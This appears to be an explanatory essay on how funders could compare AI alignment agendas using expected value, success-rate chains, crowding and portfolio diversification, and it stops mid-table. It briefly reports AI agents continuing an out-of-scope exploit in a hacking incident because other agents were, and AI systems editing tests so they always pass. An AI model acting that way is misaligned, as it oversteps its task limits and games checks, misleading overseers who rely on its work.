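# How funders can value alignment research agendas when no one knows which will matter

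## What a funder of alignment research has to decide

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems, including ones more capable than people, pursue what their developers and users intend. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people who put a purpose into a machine had better be sure it is the purpose they want. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) gives a recent example of what can go wrong. In a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, AI agents took part in an attack outside their task. One agent wrote that the exploit was out of scope but that it should continue, because the task was otherwise impossible and the other agents were doing it.

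The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems and funds safety research, considers today's methods of training and controlling AI likely to be insufficient for future systems. Researchers are working on better ones through several research agendas, which are lines of work whose practitioners share methods and assumptions about what will make AI safe. A funder with a fixed budget has to judge the value of each agenda, because funding one leaves less for the others. Funders admit that they are partly guessing. OpenAI said in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which announced $7.5 million for outside researchers, that it did not yet know which approaches would last as AI improves.

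### Four agendas

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained AI model, in order to explain, predict or change its behaviour. Developers specify how a model learns, but what it learns is spread over billions of numbers that nobody wrote, and researchers try to make sense of them. A probe is a small classifier that tests whether information, such as the length of a sentence, can be recovered from the activity in one layer of the model. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. A sparse autoencoder breaks the same activity into a large set of features, and researchers hope that each corresponds to something a person can recognise. This work matters for safety because a model could pass every behavioural test and still be dangerous, and a look inside might reveal the danger. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey the field in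 *Understanding AI from the Inside* and find it unclear whether current methods are good enough to catch such cases. Researchers in the field also disagree about whether to aim for complete understanding or for practical usefulness.

Scalable oversight covers methods that let people judge AI work too hard or too large for them to check unaided. Much of training consists of rewarding a model for good answers, which works only if someone can tell which answers are good. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes an everyday failure in which AI systems, given slightly misconfigured programming exercises, often edit the tests so that they always pass instead of solving the problem. The best-known remedy is debate, in which two strong AI systems argue over whether an answer is right and a human judges. The theory is that a person can follow an argument about a flaw they would never have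 found alone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes earlier experiments with four oversight games, including debate. For a given gap in strength between the overseer and the overseen system, debate had the highest success rate. But success in all four games fell as the overseen system grew stronger, which is a problem for an agenda meant to deal with very strong systems.

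Learning from AI feedback means training a model on another AI model's judgements instead of people's. In the older method, human raters compare pairs of answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Human raters are slow and expensive, and Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, replaces most of them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes two stages. The model first writes answers, criticises them against a list of principles and revises them. It then writes pairs of answers, an AI evaluator picks the better of each pair, and these choices become the training signal. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that people still write the principles. Bias or overconfidence in the AI evaluator can pass into any model it helps to train.

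Foundational theory is mathematical or conceptual work that should hold for future AI systems whatever their design. For example, *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) starts from a function *f*, from inputs to outputs, that encodes what people truly want and is hard for people to compute but easy for an AI system. The problem is how to train a system to compute *f*, and how to check that a trained system does. Earlier theorists generally treated this as a matter of computing power, and assumed that *f* belonged to a class of problems in which a weak checker can verify a strong solver's answer. The paper argues that an AI system's advantage probably lies more in facts it has learned about the world, so a theory of oversight has to be a theory of learning.

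A funder might also reasonably pay for a proof that a guarantee is impossible, if it stops other people from pursuing that guarantee. Großmann cites a 2026 proof that, for sufficiently general AI architectures, no procedure can decide whether a system satisfies a given alignment property on every possible input. This is a worst-case result and doesn't rule out guarantees about more restricted systems.

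Research agendas overlap. A theorem about debate, for example, belongs to both scalable oversight and foundational theory, and a funder who counts it under only one may overlook that it depends on the other.

### From a result to a safer world

A good paper protects nobody by itself. A theory of change is the chain of steps by which researchers expect their work to make the world safer. For interpretability the chain has four steps:

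1. **The tool works.** An explanation of a model's behaviour has to be true of the model, and plausibility to a human reader is no proof of that. A wrong explanation can be worse than none, because people may trust a dangerous model on the strength of it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) lists this false confidence among the agenda's main risks.
2. **It works on stronger models.** The same review warns that the cost of interpretability may grow faster than the capabilities of the models, which could put a full understanding of future systems out of reach.
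3. **Developers use it.** A company has to build the tool into its training or its release checks, at some cost in time and money. Progress in the laboratory does not guarantee this. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports progress on scalable oversight in limited scenarios, but no documented case of a leading AI company using its protocols in production.
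4. **What it finds changes a decision.** Suppose the tool flags signs of deception in a model a week before release. If the company releases the model anyway, or if ordinary tests would have caught the problem, the tool has made no difference.

Let p₁ be the chance that the tool works, p₂ the chance that it works on stronger models given that it works at all, and p₃ and p₄ the chances of the remaining two steps, each given the steps before it. The chance that all four steps hold is p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄, which can easily be below one half even when each step looks likely. Improving one step also does less good when the others are unlikely to hold, so paying to perfect a tool that no developer intends to use achieves almost nothing.

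The chain is a simplification, since research can also be useful indirectly. For example, interpretability can help diagnose why training on human feedback went wrong, or show which of the problems theorists worry about occur in real models. Agendas also differ in which step is doubtful. Developers already use learning from AI feedback, so the main doubt is whether AI evaluators will stay trustworthy as the models they judge get stronger. Foundational theory may be general enough to apply to stronger models, but it is still far from anything a developer could use.

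### Three kinds of uncertainty

A funder who tries to fill in these probabilities will find that they are uncertain in different ways.

Some of the uncertainty is technical, about whether an agenda will achieve its own goals. For example, can researchers give true explanations of a large model? Does debate lead judges to the right answer? Funders can reduce this kind of uncertainty by paying for experiments.

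Funders have to judge whether an agenda would matter if it succeeded, separately from whether it will succeed. An agenda could meet all its goals and still prove irrelevant because AI systems came to work differently, another method solved the problem first, or the danger lay elsewhere. OpenAI gives the first of these reasons for supporting outside research, saying that progress may depend on breakthroughs that change the alignment problem and which approaches are useful. Großmann describes a version of the last, in which AI systems that each do what their own users intend could still cause great harm together through competition and feedback between them. Experiments on today's models provide little evidence about either possibility.

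A funder also faces deep uncertainty, which means that people cannot agree on the probabilities of what may happen, or even on the right model. For example, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants AI development to stop until someone has solved the alignment problem. Großmann objects that this treats alignment as a problem that can be solved once and for all, when it is an ongoing task that changes with the environment. Averaging the two sides' probabilities of a solution by some given year would not help, because on Großmann's view there is no such event to assign a probability to.

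### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project shows how large the decision can be. The fund opened on 30 July 2025 with £15 million from a coalition of governments, companies and philanthropic donors, and offered between £50,000 and £1 million per project. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, it drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and the coalition funded 60. New partners had by then brought the total to over £27 million, which works out at roughly £450,000 a project. (Private philanthropy can go much higher: Coefficient Giving, in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, announced $160 million for a single new organisation, Resolution.)

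Fewer than one application in thirteen succeeded, and most of the rejections came at the first stage, when the institute had the least information. It turned down about 700 applicants at that stage based on a short form, with up to 500 words on the problem and 500 on the planned results. The published timetable allowed one week between the deadline and the outcome. About 60% of the applicants who got through received money.

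The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* sets out five criteria for that stage. A proposal has to be relevant to the fund's research priorities, feasible within its time and budget, and innovative, meaning more than an incremental improvement. It also has to be actionable, with clear outputs and a "pathway for impact" (a theory of change), and its team has to seem able to deliver it. Shortlisted applicants then worked for a few weeks with an adviser from the institute to improve their theory of change, plan and budget. To avoid advocacy bias, the adviser did not sit on the panel that judged the result.

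The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) states that applications had to pass all five criteria and that the fund had no preference between theory and experiment or between immediate and long-term effects. The fund pays monthly in arrears against milestone reports, and can stop funding a project if the team cannot complete it.

These five criteria are sensible for telling sound proposals from unsound ones, but a reviewer can apply them all to a proposal without looking at any other. The winners include economists who model how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time, and a Stanford team testing a training algorithm that should make the outcome of training easier to predict. Both projects may be excellent, but the criteria don't help a funder decide which of the two fields should get the next grant. That depends on marginal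 value, which is the good that the next unit of money would do given what funders are already spending. Having no preference between early and late results is also a position, and it is hard to defend for anyone who expects very capable AI within a few years. Each funder in the coalition could also score applications by its own criteria, so funders may have made such comparisons privately.

The UK government said in February 2026 that a second round of alignment funding would open that summer (*OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*). By August the fund's website, the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, said a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants. In October the government allocated the institute £120 million for testing, research and technical standards (EconoTimes,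 *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs*, 2026), but this was not a new alignment round.

### What drug and energy research can lend

Other fields have long faced similar choices. A new medicine commonly takes a decade or more to reach patients, and most candidates that enter human trials fail. So drug companies pay for trials in stages, starting with a small safety trial and funding a larger one only if the results are good. Governments fund research on energy technologies whose value depends on fuel prices and climate policy decades ahead. Economists and decision analysts have developed methods for valuing such projects. Alignment research has the same long delays and frequent failures, and its funders can also release money in stages, as the Alignment Project does with its milestones.

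However, the comparison is weak in some important ways. A drug company can estimate how many patients will buy a medicine and at what price. Alignment research has no sales, even when it succeeds. Its main benefit is preventing a disaster, and the funder has to use judgement to put a value on that.

Alignment research also has no agreed endpoint. Researchers running a cancer trial can decide in advance to count the patients alive after five years. In alignment, Großmann notes, the target might be a user's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests or values, and a system can get closer to one while moving away from another. Funders can't rely on harm as the measure either, because a well-aligned system may cause it by accident and a misaligned one may cause none. Großmann concludes that alignment is not solvable in general, but accepts that narrow, well-specified objectives are achievable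 under restricted conditions. A funder need not accept the general conclusion, and a single project can have a clear endpoint. It is harder to judge safety from many such results. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) counts this among the tasks that are hard to supervise, because researchers measure proxies for alignment and then have to draw an overall conclusion from correlated evidence.

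Alignment funders also have no record of past results from which to calculate a success rate. Drug analysts can look up how past candidates fared at each stage of testing, but no alignment agenda has yet gone from first idea to a proven effect on systems more capable than people. A funder can borrow the structure of the drug and energy methods, though most of the numbers that go into them will be somebody's opinion.

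There are five competing views on what a funder should do in this position. The most direct is to estimate each agenda's expected value, which is its chance of success times the good that success would do, and fund the agenda with the highest. A second is to spread the money across agendas that fail for different reasons, so that one mistaken assumption can't make them all fail. A third, from finance, is to make small early investments in foundational work and decide later, with better information, whether to enlarge them. Specialists in deep uncertainty hold a fourth view. They distrust the probability estimates and look for choices that hold up tolerably well across rival forecasts. The fifth comes from a debate among interpretability researchers and concerns whether a funder should reward deep understanding or only work that passes a test of usefulness.

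## Fund the agenda with the highest expected value

Every grant reflects a judgement that the money will do more good there than elsewhere, and people who favour ranking by expected value want the funder to write that judgement down. The funder works out each agenda's expected value, subtracts the cost, and funds the agendas that rank highest.

Funding the agenda with the highest expected value has advantages over approving whatever looks sound. An unlikely agenda can compete with a safe one, because a large enough payoff makes up for a small chance of success. The rule also makes disagreements easier to locate. If one adviser puts the chance that developers will use an interpretability tool at 0.4 and another puts it at 0.9, they know what to argue about. If the estimates are sound, a funder who makes many grants, each a small part of the total, will do more good on average by this rule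 than by any other, but getting sound estimates is most of the difficulty.

### How drug companies value a risky project

Drug companies commonly value a medicine in development by its risk-adjusted net present value. An analyst lists what the project would cost or earn in each future year and multiplies each amount by the chance that the project gets that far. The analyst then discounts it, because money that arrives later is worth less today:

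value today = the sum, over all years *t*, of *P*ₜ × *C*ₜ / (1 + *r*)ᵗ

Here *C*ₜ is the amount earned in year *t* (negative for a cost), *P*ₜ is the chance that the project reaches that payment, and *r* is the discount rate. A late trial counts for less than its full cost because the company won't pay for it if the drug fails earlier.

The chances come from records of past drug development. *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018) draws on 406,038 database entries on trials of more than 21,000 compounds between 2000 and 2015. A drug normally goes through three phases of human trials. Phase 1 tests safety, Phase 2 tests whether the drug works against a given disease, and Phase 3 tests it on more patients and against the alternatives. The table compares that paper's results with an earlier analysis of 7,455 drug programmes by the trade body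 BIO and two partners, summarised in *Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models*.

| Step | Wong and colleagues | Earlier analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 to Phase 2 | 66.4% | 63.2% |
| Phase 2 to Phase 3 | 58.3% | 30.7% |
| Phase 3 to approval | 59.0% | 49.6% |
| Phase 1 to approval | 13.8% | 9.6% |

The earlier success rates for the three steps multiply to the overall rate (0.632 × 0.307 × 0.496 = 0.096). The newer ones multiply to about 23%, but the overall rate is given as 13.8%. One reason is that Wong and colleagues left unfinished programmes out of the overall rate. A drug that was still in Phase 2 when the data ended counts as a success at Phase 1 but is excluded from the 13.8% calculation.

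The two studies cover overlapping years of the same industry, but their Phase 2 success rates differ by a factor of almost two. Wong and colleagues think the difference may come from their assumption that a drug recorded in Phases 1 and 3 but not in Phase 2 had passed Phase 2. The choice of comparison group matters even more. Their overall success rate is 3.4% for cancer drugs and 33.4% for vaccines against infectious diseases, and the cancer rate rose from 1.7% in 2012 to 8.3% in 2015. If estimates based on hundreds of thousands of records can vary this much, a funder of alignment research should expect much larger errors.

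### A theory of change as a series of phases

Funders can treat the steps in a theory of change like the phases of clinical trials. For interpretability, illustrative chances might be 0.8 that the tool works, 0.5 that it works on stronger models, 0.7 that developers use it, and 0.7 that its findings change a decision. Multiplying these gives about 0.20.

Writing the steps out separately shows which results would be worth most to the funder. Proof that the tool works on today's models would raise the overall chance only from 0.20 to about 0.25. A convincing demonstration on a much stronger model would settle the first two steps and raise it to 0.49. Passing Phase 2 similarly raises a drug's chance of approval from 15.2% to 49.6%, on the earlier industry figures.

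In the drug data, Wong and colleagues record a success at one phase when the company goes on to the next, so a drug that did well in its trial but that the company then dropped counts as a failure. In alignment research, the more likely mistake is to count a failure as a success, because an agenda can win its next grant for its interesting papers without having completed any step in the chain.

### The running example

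Suppose a funder with £40 million is choosing among four agendas. Each agenda costs £20 million, and a success is worth £200 million. All these figures are illustrative. Assume for now that an agenda achieves nothing without the grant, so the grant accounts for its entire chance of success.

| Agenda | Chance of success | Expected benefit | Net value after cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalable oversight | 0.30 | 60 | +40 |
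| Learning from AI feedback | 0.28 | 56 | +36 |
| Interpretability | 0.20 | 40 | +20 |
| Foundational theory | 0.08 | 16 | −4 |

On these figures the funder should pay for scalable oversight and learning from AI feedback, for a total net value of 76. Replacing the second with interpretability would bring the total down to 60. (Adding net values in this way assumes that a second success is worth as much as the first, which depends on how the agendas' chances interact.)

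The table also shows what someone would have to believe to choose differently. Interpretability overtakes learning from AI feedback if its chance of success is above 0.28, or if its success is worth more than 280 while the others stay at 200. Foundational theory breaks even at a chance of 0.10 or a payoff of 250. A supporter of theory could reasonably believe the payoff is that high, since a guarantee that applies to any AI design may be worth more than a tool for current ones.

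### When nobody knows how hard the problem is

A figure like 0.08 is hard to defend when nobody can say whether a problem will take ten million pounds or ten billion to solve. In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt (2014) works out what a funder can still conclude about such problems. His examples include fusion power and a concrete description of human values.

He assumes that each problem has a fixed difficulty *D*. Spending less than *D* in total achieves nothing, and spending *D* solves the problem. The funder doesn't know *D* even to the nearest power of ten. As a rough test of such ignorance, there should be no amount *X* for which the funder is more than 30% confident that *D* lies between *X* and 10*X*. Cotton-Barratt then spreads the probability evenly over the orders of magnitude between the lowest plausible difficulty, *x*, and the highest, *y*. The chance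 of success by the time total spending reaches *z* is

ln(*z*/*x*) / ln(*y*/*x*)

Every doubling of total spending therefore raises the chance of success by the same amount. The next unit of money raises it by 1/(*z* × ln(*y*/*x*)), which is inversely proportional to the amount already spent.

For example, suppose the difficulty lies between 1 and 10,000, with a 25% chance of falling in each tenfold range. Raising spending from 10 to 20 adds about 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success. Raising it from 100 to 110 costs the same but adds only about one point. The first increase therefore adds about seven times as much as the second, and this ratio is the same whatever the limits *x* and *y* are.

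The ratio shrinks a little once the funder takes past failure into account. If 100 units have failed to solve a problem, its difficulty must be above 100, so the probability is spread over a narrower range. The next unit then adds 1/(*z* × ln(*y*/*z*)) to the chance of success. With the same limits, a further 10 units have a 10% chance of success after 10 have failed and a 2.1% chance after 100 have failed, so the less crowded problem is still the better choice by a factor of about five.

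An agenda contains many problems, but the rule may still hold. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, argues that returns are also roughly logarithmic in fields made up of many one-off problems that don't resemble each other. His data include drug approvals.

One of the model's known weak points is that it assumes the problem can be solved. When a reader raised this, Cotton-Barratt replied that the funder should multiply the value of the work by the chance that a solution exists. That discount could be large for foundational theory, because theorists have already found impossibility proofs for general guarantees.

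The rule also fails when part of the cost is known in advance. If solving a problem requires a task known to cost 1,000, spending only 900 leaves almost no chance of success. For example, an interpretability method may need a full-scale trial on a leading model, which takes more staff and computing than a small grant would cover. A funder who spread small sums over uncrowded agendas could fall short on every such task.

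Failure is also harder to interpret than the simple model implies. In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, Wu (2026) studies someone who must keep thinking of new approaches to a problem. A failed attempt may mean that the approach was bad or that the problem is hard. When sparse autoencoders give disappointing results, for example, a funder has to decide whether the method is poor or interpretability itself is hard.

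### How crowded each agenda is

To apply the one-over-*z* rule, a funder needs to know how much work each agenda already gets. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates the number of full-time researchers in dozens of narrow lines of work. Its categories don't match the four agendas exactly, but adding up the nearest entries gives a rough total for each agenda.

| Agenda | Nearest entries in the review | Full-time researchers |
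|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | White-box safety | 384 to 934 |
| Learning from AI feedback | Synthetic data for alignment | 50 to 150 |
| Scalable oversight | Make AI solve it | 20 to 80 |
| Foundational theory | Theory | 14 to 73 |

These numbers are rough. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and describe themselves as non-specialists in almost all of it. Some interpretability researchers probably appear under several entries, which inflates the first row. The last two rows are probably too low, because the review gives no figure for debate or for agent foundations, the branch of theory that studies idealised agents. The figure for AI feedback leaves out the company teams that adjust models after their initial training. Arb Research puts those teams at more than 500 people, some of whom surely use AI feedback.

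Fellowships give some indication of which agendas new researchers are choosing. SPAR, a part-time programme that pairs newcomers with mentors for three months, offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026. Eighteen were in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out a model's internal algorithms. About 58 more fell under alignment, evaluations and control together, so the list doesn't show how many concerned scalable oversight. Anthropic reports that its own programme has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025, but it doesn't break them down by agenda either.

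Grant records greatly understate how much work goes into interpretability. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a dataset of events and grants up to June 2026, lists only about $1 million in itemised grants for interpretability, but its count of preprints in mechanistic interpretability and related methods rose from 34 in 2020 to 657 in 2025. Anthropic and Google DeepMind employ interpretability researchers themselves, and investors have backed several interpretability start-ups. The one-over-*z* rule depends on the total amount of work, whoever pays for it.

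On Arb Research's ranges, interpretability has between 5 and 67 times as many researchers as foundational theory. If the two were equally hard and equally valuable, the next researcher would do far more good working on theory. In the running example, however, a grant to interpretability buys two and a half times the chance that a grant to theory buys. The ranges and the example can both be right only if theory is much harder, more likely to be impossible, or less likely to be useful to a developer once it succeeds. Many people believe at least one of these, but the funder should know that the ranking depends on at least one being true.

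Current headcount measures *z* imperfectly because *z* covers everything spent so far. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute worked on the mathematics of idealised agents for about a decade before it turned to communications and policy in 2024, so the gap in total effort is smaller than the gap in staff. Crowding can also be a good sign. Researchers may have gone into interpretability because it was producing results, and each newcomer can use software and trained models that earlier researchers built.

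The rule most affects learning from AI feedback, the second choice in the example. Its figure of 0.28 holds only if the agenda would make no progress without the grant, but AI companies already pay for this work because it improves their products. A grant of 20 is worth making only if it adds at least 0.10 to the chance of success. If companies would do most of the work anyway, the grant may not add that much, even if the agenda is very likely to succeed.

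### Research that also makes AI more capable

So far the calculation has assumed that a failed grant only wastes money. But some alignment research also helps companies build more powerful systems sooner, which leaves less time to make them safe. Funders have to subtract this expected harm from the agenda's net value.

Training on human feedback is the clearest case of alignment research that also advances capabilities. It began as alignment research and became an ordinary part of building commercial models. *A genealogy of AI safety* counts 25 preprints on it in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. Learning from AI feedback probably has similar effects, since it provides the same kind of training signal more cheaply. Arb Research's entry for synthetic alignment data lists drawing out a model's capabilities as one purpose of the work. Interpretability carries some of this risk too, because engineers who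 can see why a model fails may be able to make it more capable as well as safer.

In the running example, learning from AI feedback is worth 16 more than interpretability. The funder should switch to interpretability if the expected harm from AI feedback exceeds that from interpretability by more than 16, which is only 8% of the value of one success. It's hard to say whether it does. The harm depends on how much sooner the research makes powerful systems arrive. If a company would have found the same method three months later, the grant makes them arrive three months sooner.

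Some people look for research with this side effect. An alignment tax is whatever a developer gives up in money or performance to make a system safer. AE Studio, where Arb Research estimates that about 15 people do this work, looks for methods with a *negative* tax, meaning that they make a system both safer and more capable. Developers have an obvious reason to adopt such methods, so adoption, the third step in the chain, becomes much more likely. With the illustrative chances for interpretability, making adoption certain would raise the overall chance from about 0.20 to 0.28. That increase is worth about 17, so a funder could accept up to that much expected harm from faster progress in exchange. People who think that AI is already advancing dangerously fast will put the harm far higher.

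### Why the top estimate is probably too high

Even if every estimate is honest and unbiased, a decision maker who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to be worth less than estimated, as Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Some estimates are too high by chance and others too low, and the highest is more likely to be one that is too high.

The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes Smith and Winkler's simplest case, in which three options are all truly worth zero and an analyst estimates each with a random error whose standard deviation (its typical size) is one. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so the decision maker expects 0.85 and gets zero. This disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart, though less quickly than the 2006 paper reported, according to a correction Smith and Winkler published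 in 2007. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the corrected average disappointment is 0.54 instead of 0.22, and the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time. At three standard deviations, the average disappointment is 0.07 and the analyst picks the best option 98% of the time.

Choosing from a longer list makes the overestimate larger. Suppose a fund received 800 equally good proposals, about as many as the Alignment Project did, and picked the 60 with the highest scores. If the scores were noisy, the winners' scores would be too high by an average of nearly 1.9 standard deviations of the noise.

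The estimated values of the agendas in the running example are close together compared with any plausible error. Scalable oversight beats learning from AI feedback by 4, which is a difference of 0.02 in the chance of success, and no adviser can estimate such a chance to within 0.02. Suppose the typical error is 0.10, or 20 in value, and the errors are independent. On the estimates alone, scalable oversight then has a 56% chance of being better than AI feedback, and AI feedback has a 71% chance of being better than interpretability. The case for funding AI feedback ahead of interpretability is therefore much weaker than the table suggested.

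Smith and Winkler's remedy, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism", is to shrink each estimate towards a prior, meaning what the funder would have expected before looking at that agenda in particular. In the simplest version,

adjusted value = prior + *w* × (estimate − prior)

where *w* = *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²). Here *s* is how much the true values of agendas typically differ from the prior, and *e* is the typical error in an estimate. If the two are equal, *w* is one half and each estimate moves halfway to the prior. The table does this for two priors. One is 23, the average of the four estimates, and the other is zero, for a funder who thinks a typical grant barely pays for itself.

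| Agenda | Original estimate | Halfway to 23 | Halfway to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalable oversight | +40 | +31.5 | +20 |
| Learning from AI feedback | +36 | +29.5 | +18 |
| Interpretability | +20 | +21.5 | +10 |
| Foundational theory | −4 | +9.5 | −2 |

The agendas rank in the same order in both columns, so a funder with 40 to spend would make the same two grants but expect less from them. With more money, the prior would matter, because foundational theory is worth funding in one column and a loss in the other. Without a track record, nobody can say which prior is right.

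The ranking can change if some estimates deserve more trust than others. Suppose the estimate for interpretability is based on good experiments and gets a weight of 0.8, while the one for scalable oversight is mostly opinion and gets 0.3. Multiplying each estimate by its weight shrinks them to 16 and 12, which puts interpretability ahead. Funders who use this method will tend to favour agendas that can be tested now. Foundational theory is hurt most because so little of it can be tested on existing systems, though its low estimate may be too high or too low.

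Shrinking the estimates corrects for chance errors that differ from one to the next, but it does much less to correct an error they all share. If every adviser wrongly assumes that future AI systems will be built like today's language models, the estimates for scalable oversight, AI feedback and interpretability could all be too high, and a funder who had funded the top two would have relied on the same false assumption for both grants.

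## Spread money across agendas that fail for different reasons

People who favour diversifying want to avoid losing every grant to the same false assumption. They would choose a lower-ranked second agenda if it is more likely to succeed when the first one fails.

In *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* (2017), the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna argues that alignment teams should start from different assumptions because nobody knows how advanced AI will work. Some of their work will turn out to be useless, but this variety makes it more likely that at least one team is right. For example, researchers who expect future systems to closely resemble current ones tend to run experiments on current systems, while those who don't are more likely to derive safety properties from first principles or look for safer designs. Researchers also disagree about whether to specify what an AI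 system should value or have it learn this from data, and about whether future AI will be a single agent or many separately trained parts that can check each other.

Krakovna considers a line of research worthwhile if it helps cover the range of reasonable assumptions. She called the work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute somewhat controversial but quite useful, because no other group was exploring the same combination of assumptions. This standard is too generous for a funder with limited money, because an agenda based on a neglected assumption can have almost no chance of success even if the assumption is true.

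OpenAI made a similar argument for its grant to the Alignment Project. It concentrates its own research on methods that can keep pace with more capable models, and this work often needs computing power and access to models that outsiders lack. If today's dominant methods don't scale as the company expects, it says, the field will especially need outsiders doing foundational and "uncorrelated work". The fund's projects draw on fields such as complexity theory, game theory, cognitive science and cryptography. But an outside team will probably still fail when the company's researchers do if it uses the same methods on the same models.

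### What a second agenda adds

Suppose that one successful agenda is enough, so that a second success adds nothing. If a funder already supports agenda *A* and is considering agenda *B*, the chance that at least one succeeds is

P(*A* or *B*) = P(*A*) + P(*B* succeeds and *A* fails)

The last term is everything that *B* adds. If the two outcomes are independent, it equals P(*B*) × (1 − P(*A*)). If the agendas tend to succeed and fail together, it is smaller than that by the covariance of the two outcomes, which is P(both succeed) − P(*A*) × P(*B*).

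To show the effect in the running example, suppose there is also a 0.5 chance that today's methods carry over to much stronger systems. Each agenda's chance of success depends on whether the methods carry over, and the agendas' outcomes are otherwise independent.

| Agenda | If methods carry over | If they do not | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalable oversight | 0.60 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Learning from AI feedback | 0.56 | 0 | 0.28 |
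| Interpretability | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Foundational theory | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The overall chances are the same as before, but interpretability still has a 0.16 chance when today's methods don't carry over. This might be realistic because, according to Krakovna, researchers may learn general lessons from current systems even if future ones are different. Funders would need evidence to tell whether real agendas share weaknesses in this pattern, and the 0.5 is also open to doubt.

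If the funder pays for both oversight and AI feedback, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.40 × 0.44 = 0.824 when the methods carry over and zero when they don't. The overall chance is therefore half of 0.824, or 0.412.

If the funder pays for oversight and interpretability, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.40 × 0.76 = 0.696 when the methods carry over and 0.16 when they don't. The average is 0.428. The next table gives the results for each possible second grant, with net values in millions of pounds. The first success is still worth £200 million, and each grant still costs £20 million.

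| Agendas funded | Chance of at least one success | Chance if outcomes were independent | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight alone | 0.300 | 0.300 | +40.0 |
| Oversight and AI feedback | 0.412 | 0.496 | +42.4 |
| Oversight and interpretability | 0.428 | 0.440 | +45.6 |
| Oversight and theory | 0.356 | 0.356 | +31.2 |

Interpretability is the best choice for the second grant, although it ranks third on its own. The second grant matters only if oversight fails, and that failure is evidence that today's methods don't carry over, lowering the chance that they do from 0.50 to 0.29. AI feedback's chance of success then drops from 0.28 to 0.16, while interpretability's drops only from 0.20 to 0.18.

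This result holds even for a funder who doesn't mind risk, because diversifying here raises the expected benefit. Investors in shares, by contrast, usually diversify to get a steadier return. The calculation differs from the earlier one only in valuing the two grants together.

Interpretability's lead of 0.016 is far smaller than the error in any adviser's estimate. The size of the change caused by the shared condition is more informative. If outcomes were independent, AI feedback would be the better second grant by about £11 million, but with the shared condition it is worse by about £3 million. AI feedback would need an overall chance of 0.32 to match interpretability, which is higher than oversight's own chance.

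In this example, a grant to foundational theory isn't worth its cost, even though theory and oversight fail for different reasons. Adding theory to a portfolio that already contains oversight raises the chance of success by only 0.056, worth about £11 million. Even if theory's whole chance of success came from cases where today's methods don't carry over, it would add 0.08, or £16 million, still less than it costs. Its supporters have to argue for a higher chance of success or a larger payoff.

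A shared condition also limits how much a funder can gain by adding agendas that depend on it. A hundred independent agendas with a 5% chance each would have a 99.4% chance of producing at least one success. If all hundred could succeed only when today's methods carry over, and that had a 50% chance of happening, the chance of any success could not exceed 50%.

### Why researchers choose similar projects

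Funders may have to look for uncorrelated work, because researchers have a reason to avoid it. In *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) study two teams that each choose a project from a range. Projects closer together in the range have more correlated outcomes, while those at the ends are more unusual and cost more. Society benefits only from the better of the two results, so it should be willing to pay extra for projects that differ.

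But the teams compete for a prize that goes entirely to the winner. When one team moves to a more unusual project, its rival becomes more likely to succeed in the cases where that team fails. Society gains from this but the team doesn't, so both teams stay too close to the middle of the range. In a second version of the model, every project costs the same and either succeeds or fails, and projects in the middle have the best odds. The teams' projects are again too similar, because society would accept somewhat worse odds for each project in return for less correlation between them. Dasgupta and Maskin conclude that academics "work on projects which are far too similar".

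Alignment researchers also compete for credit and jobs, so a funder who backs the strongest applications may end up with projects that are too similar. But this is a theoretical result, and it does not show how large the effect is. The effect should also be weaker among researchers who care more about the problem being solved than about who solves it. Krakovna mentions that funders could get more variety by holding a lottery among the proposals that pass a quality check.

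### Running several approaches at once

Military planners have long paid for competing approaches to the same problem. The economist Richard Nelson (1959) studied the practice at RAND for the US Air Force in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*. He found the case for it clearest when planners want a large technical advance, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system.

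*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) works through a numerical example that Nelson published in 1961. The Air Force wants a new fighter and can test designs by building prototypes, each of which costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Each design has a 40% chance of being good, in which case developing it takes another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise it takes another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force builds one or more prototypes at the same time and then develops the best design.

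Scherer objects that Nelson left out the option of building prototypes one after another and stopping at the first good design. The table adds that option, with a limit of three attempts.

| Strategy | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0 million | 58.0 months |
| Two at once | $88.0 million | 50.8 months |
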